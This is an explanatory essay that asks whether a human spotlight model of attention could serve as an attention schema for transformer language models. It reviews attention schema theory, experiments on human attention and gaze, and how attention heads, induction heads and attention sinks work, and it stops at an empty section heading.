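# Whether a human spotlight model of attention can serve as a schema of transformer computation

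## What is an attention schema, and why is a spotlight a doubtful one for a transformer?

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues developed attention schema theory in the early 2010s to explain how brains control attention and why people believe they have conscious experience. Its central claim is that a brain keeps a simplified, continually updated model of its own attention, called an attention schema, much as it keeps a model of where its limbs are. According to the theory, this model is useful even though it leaves out nearly everything about how attention physically works.

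Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, which often describes attention as a spotlight that a person points at one thing and then another. But these models are transformers, networks in which many components select information in parallel, with no single focus. A language model could therefore learn a description of attention that fits its own workings badly. Attention schema theory expects schemas to be crude, however, so a bad fit does not settle whether the description could serve as the model's schema.

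### Attention and the apple

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, take their definition of attention from the "biased competition" account in neuroscience. Signals in the nervous system compete, and the winners gain strength and have more influence on decisions, movement and memory. The competition begins in the circuitry of the eye and continues at every later stage. A bright flash can bias it from the bottom up, and a goal, such as finding one's keys, can bias it from the top down. Some researchers use the word "attention" only for the goal-driven part, but Graziano and Webb use it for the whole competition, which memories and emotions can win as well as sights and sounds.

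Graziano and Webb's standard example is a person looking at an apple. The visual representation of the apple has won the competition and suppressed competing representations. The brain can therefore process the apple's colour and shape accurately, but it has no basis for concluding that it is aware of the apple. For that, they argue, it also needs information about itself, as a physical and mental agent, and about the relation between itself and the apple. They write this as S+A+V, for self, attention and visual representation. V lets the person report that the apple is red, and S supports reports about the person's own body. Only A, the attention schema, supplies the information behind the words "I am aware of". The schema depicts something like a mental grip on the apple, which allows the person to react to it and remember it, and includes no information about neurons or competing signals.

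The A part, which represents attention, has to change as the person's attention changes, so an attention schema is different from a standing opinion about how minds work. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022), Graziano describes the A part as another feature of the apple, which the brain represents as automatically as redness or roundness. If the person attends less to the apple, the model changes. If they stop attending to it, the A part disappears, and it comes back when they attend to the apple again.

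An attention schema describes attention itself, rather than listing the things a person is attending to. It includes whether something attracted attention or the person directed it, how wide and intense the attention is, whether a distractor is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and choice. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, says that mistaking the schema for a list of attended things is a common misconception. In the paper's example, information about a hamburger belongs to the hamburger model rather than the attention schema.

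Graziano offers the attention schema theory to explain why people are convinced they have subjective experience. Critics answer that explaining the conviction does not explain the experience itself. Whether a system has an attention schema is a separate question from whether the schema would make it conscious.

### The body schema and the control of attention

The idea of an attention schema comes from the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. For the arm, this model includes how the joints bend, how heavy the limb is and where a given command will move it. It omits muscle attachments and bone shapes because the brain can control the arm without them.

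Graziano and Webb draw their argument for such models from control engineering. A brain could learn to reach for a cup by trying out muscle forces and reinforcing the ones that work. Or it could compute a simple model of how forces produce movements and an estimate of where the arm is now, and plan from there. The second method is more flexible, because the same description of the arm's position can be used for reaching, dodging or throwing. But errors in the body schema lead to errors in movement. If something nudges the hand toward the cup and the body schema is not updated, the person reaches too far and may knock the cup over.

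A sudden movement at the edge of vision can also capture attention in the middle of a task, and a controller with no record of the capture will have trouble correcting it. Graziano and Webb support this with an experiment by McCormick, in which a cue flashed on one side of a screen and the target was most likely to appear on the other. Participants who noticed the cue could shift their attention to the opposite side. When they did not notice it, their attention stayed with the cue and their performance suffered. Graziano and Webb think the brain had attended to the cue without modelling that it was doing so, and that control failed because the model was missing. The result fits the theory well, but it is weaker as independent evidence for a schema, because the experiment measured awareness and attention, and awareness is a sign of the schema only if one already accepts the theory.

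Graziano goes further and infers that human brains must have an attention schema because they control attention well. The arm example gives some reason for caution, since a system can learn to control something through trial and reinforcement without a model of it. It is safer to claim only that a controller benefits from a model.

Besides its use in control, a model of attention helps to predict behaviour, one's own or somebody else's, because what people attend to largely determines what they do. Graziano and Webb give the example of a tourist on safari who sees that a lion is paying close attention and gets back in the car. This second use matters for language models, which are trained to predict what people will write.

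### Having attention and having a model of it

A system can have a process without having a model of it. Graziano's example is the brain's own blood flow, which is always present and always changing. As far as anyone knows, the brain builds no model of it, and nobody can report on it by introspection. People can read about cerebral blood flow and discuss it intelligently, but what they know does not change from moment to moment as the blood moves. Graziano's example of the opposite case is the arm schema, the brain's information about the arm, which may persist as a phantom limb after the arm is amputated.

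The theory claims that attention in the brain is like the arm in this respect, and not like the blood. That is an empirical claim about brains, and it does not automatically apply to machines. An artificial network could favour some signals over others without holding any information about doing so, in which case it would have no attention schema. Even a great deal of textbook knowledge about attention, including attention in transformers, would not be a schema if it did not vary with what the network was attending to.

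Informed opinion on current language models leans toward the blood-flow case. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, an assessment of AI systems against the main theories of consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) accept that transformers arguably have an attention mechanism, but find no model of the attention process that feeds back to influence it. They base this judgement on the architecture, and add that recent studies of what happens inside trained networks complicate such judgements. According to the episode notes to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, Graziano thinks language models have some of the pieces, particularly conceptual representations, but lack the stable and automatic self-models that people have.

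### Transformers and human text

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises these lists in each layer. Information moves between tokens mostly through components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token it can draw on (in a language model, the token itself and those before it) and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. In "The apple fell because it was ripe", one head might carry information about "apple" to the position of "it", while another head in the same layer carries information about "fell" there. All the heads in a layer work simultaneously, on every token. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process starts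 again.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a transformer has attention in Graziano's sense. The name "attention heads" does not show this. Their argument is that in both the brain and the transformer, some features gain a greater influence over later processing and so over behaviour. They accept that the mechanisms may be quite different, but they see no reason why the value of a predictive model of attention should depend on how the selection works. Chandaria and colleagues give this likeness less weight, because within a single pass through the network they see no contest for a limited resource and no shifting of attention over time. If attention is defined by its effects, as Graziano and Webb define it, Farrell and colleagues have the stronger argument. The open question is then whether the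 network has a model of its attention.

If a language model has a spotlight schema, it probably learned it from human text. Developers train these models to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, and people often write about attention. Students lose focus, detectives fix on a detail, and meditators return their attention to the breath. Many of these descriptions follow a pattern that helps with prediction. For example, a character absorbed in a letter will probably not hear the door. A network that captured this pattern would have some representation of attention as a single movable focus, a text-learned spotlight. Even explanations of transformers use the same vocabulary. A narrated introduction to language models in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) correctly describes many attention operations, but it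 still likens each one to a spotlight, "each focusing on a different clue".

The same training makes it easy for a chatbot to talk about attention in the first person. *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a guest post on Daily Nous, attributes chatbots' occasional claims to be conscious to the human writing about feelings, selves and minds in their training data. Chandaria and colleagues likewise expect these systems to describe themselves fluently whether or not the descriptions draw on any self-representation. A chatbot's report that it is turning its attention to the next question is therefore very weak evidence about its attention.

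### Three possible answers

A language model comparing two contracts might write that it is now turning its attention to the second one. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, ask whether a model's descriptions of its internal states are fluent completions drawn from training data or refer to stable internal variables that the system uses to monitor and regulate its own processing. The spotlight needs a third option, because a network can contain a stable, useful representation of something other than its own processing.

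The spotlight could be a caricature of the network's own attention, a model that represents it despite distorting and omitting a great deal. In that case, the network contains some representation of a single focus, and that representation changes because the second contract has gained influence over the processing. It leaves out the many attention heads, just as the human schema leaves out neurons. This simplification alone is not an objection, since Graziano himself likens attention to a hand that moves from item to item, although he is describing a widespread competition among signals in the brain.

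The spotlight learned from text could instead be a model of human attention. It would be useful to the network for tracking what people in a text, such as a detective or a student, have noticed or missed. When the network writes as "I", it would apply the same representation to the speaker of the text, who talks like a person. Leaving out attention heads would then not be a mistake, because the spotlight would not be a model of them.

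The remaining possibility is that the phrase doesn't model anything in the network. In that case, the network produces the words about the second contract because such words tend to appear at that point in such a text, and they don't reflect any internal variable corresponding to a focus. The words may still affect what the network does next, since its output becomes part of its input, but they would do so as a user's instruction might, without having described anything in the network.

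The same representation could be both a caricature of a network's own attention and a model of human attention. Graziano proposes that people use an attention schema both to control their own attention and to understand other people's, and a network might do the same. The spotlight is doubtful chiefly because of its origin. A brain builds its schema while its own attention is shifting, whereas a network learns the spotlight from text in which people describe their attention. Normandale and colleagues advise moving beyond the spotlight metaphor. They expect a plausible attention schema in an AI system to encode how priorities change over time, how those priorities will affect later processing, and how the system uses this information for control. A representation of a moving spotlight provides none of this unless something in the network connects it to the network's own attention.

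## How do people describe attention, and how well does the description fit the human brain?

Human writing describes attention in several ways, so a language model has no single description to learn. In psychology, the spotlight began as a model of how people select what they see. In ordinary speech, people describe attention more loosely, saying that it wanders or is divided, or that a worry is at the back of their mind. An attention schema is a model of attention that the brain computes automatically, and people may be unable to put much of it into words. All three misdescribe human attention in different ways, and a network could learn some of them from text far more easily than others.

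### The psychologists' spotlight

Experiments that Michael Posner and his colleagues reported around 1980 did much to establish the spotlight model in psychology. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key when a light came on to the left or right. Before the light came on, an arrow usually pointed to the correct side. Compared with trials that had no directional cue, people responded faster when the arrow was correct and slower when it was wrong, although their eyes had not moved. Posner's group likened attention to a spotlight that makes it easier to detect whatever falls within its beam. The experiments are good evidence that people can favour one part of visual space, but they provide much less evidence about attention to a melody or a train of thought.

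In 1986 Charles Eriksen and James St. James compared attention to a zoom lens instead of a fixed beam. On their account, people can widen the region they attend to, but they then spread a limited resource over a larger area and process each part less efficiently. Psychologists have put the narrowest setting at about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The zoom lens still covers one continuous region.

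In *Attention Metaphors* (1999), Diego Fernandez-Duque and Mark Johnson argued that such comparisons carry the structure of a familiar thing over to an unfamiliar one, and that this affects which experiments scientists run. A spotlight has a source, a beam and somebody who points it, so psychologists asked how fast attention travels and whether its beam can split. The comparison doesn't explain who or what directs attention. In a later paper, Fernandez-Duque and Johnson contrasted theories in which attention causes better processing, as a light causes better seeing, with theories in which attention is the outcome of a competition. Attention schema theory starts from biased competition, a theory of the second kind, so its view of attention conflicts with the spotlight.

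### Everyday wording and the attention schema

English speakers talk of paying attention, lending half an ear, keeping one eye on the stove and pushing a worry to the back of their minds. Some of these phrases describe a single focus, but many describe attention in parts or by degrees. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an ordinary observer understands about attention, using the example of a man in a coffee house who is looking at a doughnut. The observer knows that the man's attention may be on his ex-girlfriend, who has just walked in, or on a memory. If his phone rings, the observer expects the sound to draw his attention and hold it for half a second or so, even if he does not answer. Observers also understand that he can focus or divide his attention but has a limited amount of it, and the paper compares attention to a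 fluid of limited volume. A spotlight model captures the limit and the movement, but it does not obviously explain how attention lingers on the sound, or how a second thing can get a little of the man's attention.

The attention schema overlaps with this everyday understanding but is not identical to it. As in the apple example, the schema contains the information that a person is aware of something. Graziano, in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, also describes this as having a mind occupied by the thing. Nothing in the schema needs to resemble light or have a location. For example, a person aware of a tune has no illuminated region to point to. William James's 1890 definition of attention begins with the mind "taking possession" of an object, which is closer to this account of the schema than to Posner's beam.

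Graziano and colleagues accept that attention in the brain involves more than one process. A person can attend to a place or to a colour, with or without moving their eyes, by choice or because of a sudden noise. Graziano and colleagues propose that the schema leaves out these differences and represents attention as one diffuse thing that drives behaviour. They also write that a person can be intently aware of one item and a little aware of another, so the schema they describe, unlike a strict spotlight, allows attention to have several targets at once.

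### Gaze as a beam that pushes

Graziano and colleagues think people model somebody else's attention spatially, as something like a fluid flowing from that person to whatever they are attending to. This model gives the observer a geometric shortcut for keeping track of who is attending to what. Evidence for this idea comes from an experiment about toppling paper tubes.

In *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, Guterstam, Kean and colleagues showed 157 online participants a paper tube standing on a table, with a man's face in profile to one side, looking at it. Participants tilted a line on the screen to the angle at which they thought the tube would fall over, toward the face on half the trials and away from it on the other half. If people implicitly treat gaze as a gentle push, the push should hold up a tube that leans toward the face and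 help to topple one that leans away. For each participant, the researchers took the average angle toward the face and subtracted the average angle away from it. Such a push would make this difference greater than zero.

In the 147 participants they analysed, the difference was 0.64 degrees, on an average tilt of 17.7 degrees. When the man wore a blindfold, the difference fell to 0.15 degrees, which was not reliably different from zero. A force of about a hundredth of a newton, similar to a barely noticeable breeze, would account for the bias. None of the participants guessed what the experiment was about. Guterstam and colleagues also asked a larger group how vision works, and only 5.1 percent of the 656 people who gave usable answers thought that anything leaves the eyes. Excluding people with this belief from the tilt analysis did not change the result.

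Three smaller laboratory experiments varied the scene or the instructions:

| What participants saw or heard | Participants | Difference in tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Face turned toward the tube | 25 | 0.67 |
| Face turned away from the tube | the same 25 | −0.26 |
| "He is looking at the tube" | 15 | 0.63 |
| "He is looking past the tube at the wall" | 15 | 0.12 |
| "The tube is heavy concrete" | 17 | 0.11 |

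The concrete tube is an informative control because an ordinary visual illusion of tilt should not depend on what the tube weighs. The wall condition matters more for the theory. Both groups saw the same pictures, so a difference between them would suggest that people model what the man is attending to, not just which way his eyes point. But the wall result is the least precise. With 15 participants and a standard error of 0.42 degrees, it is equally compatible with no bias and with the full bias in the other group. Guterstam and colleagues tested each condition against zero but not against each other, and they acknowledge that a tilt illusion or some other explanation might still be possible.

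Other experiments test whether the brain's motion processing treats gaze as a beam. After people watch something move steadily in one direction, still objects seem to drift the other way. *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze* sets out the prediction that a still picture of someone gazing at an object should have a similar aftereffect if the brain represents gaze as something moving from the eyes to the object. Renet, Löfström and colleagues (2026), in *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze*, tested where on the screen this effect occurs. In ten online experiments with about 100 people each, participants saw a drawn face looking at a tree for a second and a half, then a patch of moving dots. When the dots appeared on the face's line of sight, 1.36 percent of them had to move toward the tree before participants were equally likely to call the motion leftward or rightward.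 The effect was not significant at four other heights, or at any height when the face was blindfolded.

The beam hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than a list of significant and non-significant results makes it look. Renet and colleagues excluded 47 percent of their participants, mostly for poor performance on even the easiest dots. On the line of sight, the blindfolded face still produced a shift of 0.55 percent, and the gap between that and 1.36 percent is only about one and a half times its standard error. Guterstam is an author of both the tube study and the dot study, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. The two studies make it plausible that people have a slight, unconscious tendency to treat gaze as a beam, but its size and cause are uncertain.

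Even if the effect is real, this beam differs from the psychologists' spotlight. The beam runs from the eyes to an object and pushes on it, whereas the spotlight improves the processing of whatever it lands on. Both have a source, a direction and a single target.

### Recognising how attention moves

An attention schema should also describe how attention changes over time. Ziman (2025), in *Modeling the Attention of Others*, hypothesizes that people innately model where somebody's attention is now and where it might go next. Gueguen and Lockwood (2023), in *Social psychology*, describe the experiments behind this hypothesis, which Ziman ran with colleagues at Princeton. Across eight experiments, 118 participants watched films of a bright spot moving around a scene. In some films the spot followed the recorded gaze of a real person. In others the researchers had scrambled the order of the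 positions, run the path backwards, mirrored it or laid it over the wrong picture. In nearly all cases participants could tell the real path from the altered one, and could even tell two people's gaze patterns apart.

Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so Farrell and colleagues argue that they were not learning an arbitrary distinction during the task and must already have had an implicit predictive model of attention. The participants do seem to have had prior knowledge, but it could have been about eye movements or about what people like to look at. Viewers certainly have expectations about the latter. Dawson, Kingstone and Foulsham (2021) found, in *Theory of mind affects the interpretation of another person's focus of attention*, that participants who believed a cursor showed someone's gaze were more inclined to see it as directed at faces than at objects.

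The moving-spot task cannot show that people think of attention as a single focus, because the researchers chose to display one spot before any participant made a judgement. The display has one spot because a pair of eyes normally points at one place. Other experiments suggest that people's model of attention includes more than a line of sight. According to *Are you with me?*, viewers could tell whether a person's attention was on the outside world or turned inward. They were correct 62 percent of the time with short videos and 56 percent with still photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy was close to chance when the pictures did not include the eyes. *Social perception of other people's covert attention in a real-world setting* reports that people spontaneously use small involuntary cues to detect where someone is attending without looking there.

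People also represent why attention moved. Graziano and colleagues describe an experiment by Pesquita and co-workers in which viewers of a video implicitly registered whether an actor had chosen to attend to an object or the object had caught the actor's attention. *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* reports that patterns of activity in the left temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, carried information about whether attention was self-directed or drawn from outside.

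All of this concerns other people's attention, but a schema is supposed to help control one's own. Christian, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they monitored their own attention and someone else's. In one task, participants attended to their breathing and pressed a button when they noticed their minds had wandered. In the other, they watched a video of an actor doing the same exercise and pressed the button when the actor's attention seemed to lapse. The researchers analyzed brain activity in the three seconds before each press and used breath-counting tasks as controls. Both monitoring tasks involved a similar set of areas, including the temporo-parietal junction. This supports Graziano's proposal that people use related machinery for both, but a single brain area can do several jobs, and Christian and colleagues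 say the two kinds of monitoring are clearly not identical.

### What a network could learn from text

A language model can learn about people's implicit model of attention only if that model affects what they write. The pushing beam probably affects writing very little. The participants in the tube experiment did not know they were treating gaze as a force, and nearly everyone in the survey described vision correctly. Stories and idioms do contain traces of a beam. Guterstam and colleagues mention Superman's eyes, the evil eye and the feeling of a stare boring into someone, and suspect that such ideas last because they match the implicit model. But a network could learn all these phrases as idioms without acquiring anything like the bias that shifted people's judgements of a paper tube.

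The awareness that the schema attributes to people is much easier to find in text. Novels, witness statements and news reports constantly record who noticed, overlooked, realised or forgot something. If the theory is correct, the idea of awareness behind these sentences comes from the writer's attention schema. A network could also learn from such sentences that people can be half aware of something or aware of two things at once.

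Posner's spotlight appears mostly in textbooks and popular explanations, which state explicitly that attention is like a beam. Such passages could teach a network to explain the metaphor, but they are a small part of what people write about attention. A spotlight learned from text is therefore likely to be softer than the scientific model. It would have one main focus at most moments, other things that receive less attention, and a person who can redirect the focus or lose control of it. This is an inference from the kinds of writing that exist, not a measurement of any network.

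A model can train on an enormous amount of human description and still lack a basic skill that people use to track one another's attention. *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025) reports a test of 111 models that process both pictures and text. When asked to work out what a person in a photograph was looking at, 94 of them did no better than chance, while 65 human participants scored close to perfect. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

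### Competition at many stages

Suppose a network did learn a spotlight model of attention from text. Before comparing that model with a transformer, it helps to know how well it describes attention in the people who wrote the text.

Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out the biased competition account in 1995, and recordings from single neurons in monkeys illustrate it. A visual neuron responds to one region of the visual field, which can contain one object that the neuron responds to strongly and another that it responds to weakly. When both are present, the neuron's response typically falls between its responses to each alone. If the monkey then attends to one object, the response moves toward the level that object would produce alone, so attending to the weakly preferred object lowers the response. A spotlight doesn't fit this decrease because it can only add light, while attention here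 changes which of the two signals determines the neuron's output.

This competition happens in many brain areas, and no single area controls the spotlight. A person's goals partly support the idea of an agent who directs attention, but they are only one of the influences on the competition.

Different stages of processing can also favour different places at the same moment. Shioiri, Ishii and colleagues (2016), in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, measured brain responses while people tracked a moving target among flickering disks. The effect of attention on the response to the flicker was greatest ahead of the target, while its effect on a separate response, called P3, was greatest at the target itself. This is a brief conference report, but if it is correct, the spotlight's location depends on which brain response is used to measure it.

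Attention to features poses a different problem for the spotlight model, in which attention favours everything in one place, whatever its features. In 1999 Stefan Treue and Julio Martínez-Trujillo reported that when monkeys attended to motion in a particular direction on one side of a display, neurons tuned to that direction also responded more strongly to motion on the other side. The same kind of selection helps someone search a crowd for a red umbrella by favouring red things across the whole scene.

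### Can the focus split?

In 2000, Edward Awh and Harold Pashler tested whether attention has a single focus. They briefly showed participants a grid of 23 letters and two digits and asked them to report the digits. Cues marked the two positions where digits were most likely to appear, with another position between them. If attention covered a single region, that region would have to include the middle position to reach both cued ones, and digits there should benefit too. Participants were much more accurate at the cued positions than at the one in between.

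In 2004, Stephanie McMains and David Somers looked for the same split in the brain. Their participants monitored two rapid streams of characters at separate places on a screen while ignoring a stream between them. Brain scans showed two separate areas of increased activity in the visual cortex, including its earliest stage, with no comparable increase for the ignored stream.

Critics replied that a single focus might jump quickly between the two places, and that a brain scan, which averages over seconds, would blur the jumps together. Bert Jans, Judith Peters and Peter De Weerd reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that few experiments had ruled out this and other alternatives. Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries reported evidence for jumping in 2012. When people monitored two places, their ability to detect a faint change at each place rose and fell about four times a second, improving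 at one as it got worse at the other. That finding is also disputed. Geoffrey Brookshire showed in 2022 that a common statistical method in this field can mistake irregular fluctuation for a regular rhythm.

The spotlight model has difficulties whether attention splits between two places or alternates between them. If it splits, there is sometimes more than one focus. If it alternates several times a second, there may be one focus at each instant, but it moves without the person choosing or noticing, so someone who says they are steadily watching both places is wrong about their own attention. How people usually distribute attention may also depend on upbringing. In the Mayan town of San Pedro La Laguna in Guatemala, researchers have observed toddlers and caregivers keeping up with several events at once, while middle-class families of European descent in the United States more often turned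 from one event to another.

Some psychologists doubt that attention is a single thing. Bernhard Hommel and colleagues argued in *No One Knows What Attention Is* (2019) that the word covers a collection of different processes, and that researchers should study how brains select actions instead of looking for an attention system. Ruth Rosenholtz argued in *Visual Attention in Crisis* (2024) that some failures psychologists had blamed on limited attention come from the poor detail of peripheral vision. By contrast, the philosopher Wayne Wu thinks attention has a clear enough definition, as the selection of something to guide behaviour. Attention schema theory can survive much of this criticism because it does not require a single mechanism. It does require the many competitions to have an overall outcome, with some information having more influence than the rest on what a person does and remembers,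 because otherwise a schema of attention would have nothing to represent.

### The parts of the spotlight that hold up

Limited capacity is the best-supported part of the spotlight description. People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to see another in plain view. They can follow only about four moving objects among identical ones. When two signals come in quick succession and each requires its own response, the second response is delayed. Talking on a hands-free phone impairs driving about as much as talking on a hand-held one, so having a hand occupied cannot be the only cause. These limits probably have several causes, and a spotlight of fixed power is at best shorthand for them, but it correctly implies that attending more to one thing usually means attending less to others.

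The idea that attention moves also fits the brain, in that the favoured information changes and people can often change it on purpose. The idea of a main focus fits too, with qualifications. Graziano and colleagues write that "one or a few" sets of information win the overall competition at any moment, and that attention typically has one focus while some of it can go to secondary targets. This description is usually enough to predict whether a man in a coffee house will reach for a doughnut or a phone.

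The spotlight model is wrong about almost every aspect of how the brain selects information. The brain has no beam and no separate operator directing one. It selects at many stages, and it can select a colour across a whole scene. The model is still a fair approximation of which few things dominate a person's behaviour at a given moment, except when attention is divided. It fits a transformer's attention heads poorly, but it also fits neurons poorly, so that mismatch alone does not distinguish transformers from people. A more informative comparison is whether a few things also dominate a transformer's overall behaviour because its capacity is limited.

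## How does a transformer route information, and what would a spotlight miss?

A transformer adds up the information that all its attention heads copy, and no component selects one thing for the whole network to attend to. A few tokens could still dominate the result, as a few signals usually dominate a person's behaviour. The attention weights alone do not show whether this happens, because a head can give nearly all its weight to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

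### One attention head, step by step

Language models still use the basic attention mechanism that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Suppose a model has read "Maria phoned Tom", and each word is one token. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At first it encodes little more than the word at that position, and later layers add information about the context.

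A single head working at the position of "Tom" multiplies the vector there by a matrix learned in training to produce a shorter vector called the query. A second matrix turns the vector at each of the three positions into a key, and a third turns the same vectors into values. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at "Tom", the keys represent what information is available at each position, and the values contain the information the head will copy.

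The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key: it multiplies them number by number and adds the products. It then divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the query. Without this division, long queries would tend to produce extreme scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would slow training. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

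score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Here *i* is the position that receives information and *j* is a position that supplies it. The sum runs over *i* and every position before it. If "Maria", "phoned" and "Tom" score 2.89, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 18, 1 and 1, and the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. A last matrix converts the total to the length of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at "Tom". For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write the weighting and adding as

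Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values.

The queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while the values and the last matrix determine what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two operations are completely separable. A head with most of its attention weight on "Maria" might copy only the information that the word is a name, and another head with the same attention weights might copy that it is the subject of the sentence. A spotlight has a location, but nothing in it corresponds to the choice of what to copy.

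Softmax makes tokens compete for weight. If the score for "phoned" also rises to 2.89, the weight on "Maria" drops from 0.9 to 0.49, although the score for "Maria" has not changed. This is the part of a transformer that most resembles the biased competition between signals in the brain. It also fits the spotlight model, since more weight in one place means less elsewhere. But tokens compete within each head separately, and some newer designs leave out the softmax in part of the network to save computation, so tokens there do not compete in this way.

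### From one head to thousands

Vaswani and colleagues put eight heads in each layer because they reasoned that a single head must average over everything it draws on, whereas several heads can collect different kinds of information from different positions. Each head's attention weights are computed without using those of the other heads in the layer. Elhage and colleagues show that the standard calculation is equivalent to running each head independently and adding all their outputs to the residual stream. Because each head works with a small part of the residual stream vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, two heads can write to the same position without interfering.

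Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, are well behind the best current ones, but Meta published their dimensions. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest has 126 layers of 128 heads each. Each head computes one distribution of attention weights per token, so the model computes 16,128 distributions per token, or about 16 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Even the smallest model in the family, with 32 layers of 32 heads, computes 1,024 per token.

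The layers run in sequence, so heads in earlier layers can affect heads in later ones. A head in layer 40 compares queries and keys that reflect the output of heads in the first 39 layers. Information can therefore reach a position in several steps. A head can depend on a word it gives no weight, because an earlier head has copied information from that word to a position that the later head does give weight to.

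### Averaging the heads

The simplest way to get a spotlight out of so many distributions is to average them. Suppose two heads at "Tom" have opposite preferences, one with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on the three words and the other with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Their average has two equal peaks and no single focus. If three heads are of the first kind and one is of the second, "Maria" gets more than two thirds of the average weight:

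| Heads at "Tom" | Maria | phoned | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Three of the first kind, one of the second | 0.6875 | 0.05 | 0.2625 |

With four heads, it is fair to say that attention is mainly on "Maria", although this leaves out a head that attends strongly to "Tom". With two heads that disagree, any single focus would be wrong for one of them. How well a spotlight summarises a transformer therefore depends much more on how far its heads agree, which can change from one token to the next, than on how many heads it has. Even a thousand heads have a clear focus if they all attend mainly to "Maria".

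Even an exact average of the heads' weights loses information. Two heads that each gave 0.475 to "Maria" and 0.475 to "Tom" would have the same average as the two specialised heads in the first row. But the specialised heads can copy different information from each name and keep it separate, while each of the other two heads blends information from both names. This difference could affect the model's next word, and neither a spotlight nor a map of average weights would show it.

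### Heads with particular jobs

Researchers have worked out what some heads do. The best-known kind is the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If a text contains "Maria phoned Tom" and later "Maria" again, an induction head raises the probability of "phoned". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers achieve this:

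1. At the first "phoned", the earlier head copies in the information that the previous word was "Maria".
2. At the second "Maria", the later head's query matches positions that follow an earlier "Maria", so it gives a high weight to "phoned".
3. The later head copies "phoned" and makes it more likely as the next word.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this behaviour on random repeated sequences, and found that they appear early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. For small models they also had causal evidence, because removing the heads greatly reduced that ability. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed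 above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. A small share of the heads can therefore account for most of a particular ability.

Induction can be quite abstract. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attended to the line break after an earlier "dream" and copied that break. Other heads matched words across languages or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

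The same study includes a warning against naming heads too quickly. A head that researchers knew for measuring the width of lines of text also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) matches heads to types of reasoning in several families of models and concludes that the models organise reasoning much as people do. The specialisation looks real, but the likeness to human cognition is less certain because the tests sorted heads by human categories to begin with. Luger and colleagues also found that a head's behaviour on one task seldom matches its behaviour on text in general.

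### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads put most of their weight on a token that carries almost no information, usually the first one in the text, which is often just a marker for the beginning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues report that 78 percent of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 46 percent in the smallest. The remaining heads in the large model, about 3,500, spread their weight more widely.

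A head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing useful to copy, and the first token is a convenient place to put them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can draw on the first one, which can draw on no other and so stays the same whatever follows. In a head that Barbero and colleagues examined in Google's Gemma 7B, the first token also had the shortest value vector. Because that vector is very short, putting nearly all the weight on it adds very little to the residual stream. When the previous token is an apostrophe, this head gives it a high weight and copies a great deal. Otherwise, it puts nearly all its weight on the first token.

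Barbero and colleagues argue that resting is useful because each round of copying makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and a deep network could blend them until they were hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They also found that small models trained on very short texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many, as one would expect if sinks limit blending.

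Attention sinks are a serious problem for any spotlight based on attention weights. In a typical prompt, almost 80 percent of the attention weight in the largest Llama model goes to the opening marker. An average over the model's heads would nearly always show a single clear focus on that marker, a token with almost no meaning.

### Why weight differs from influence

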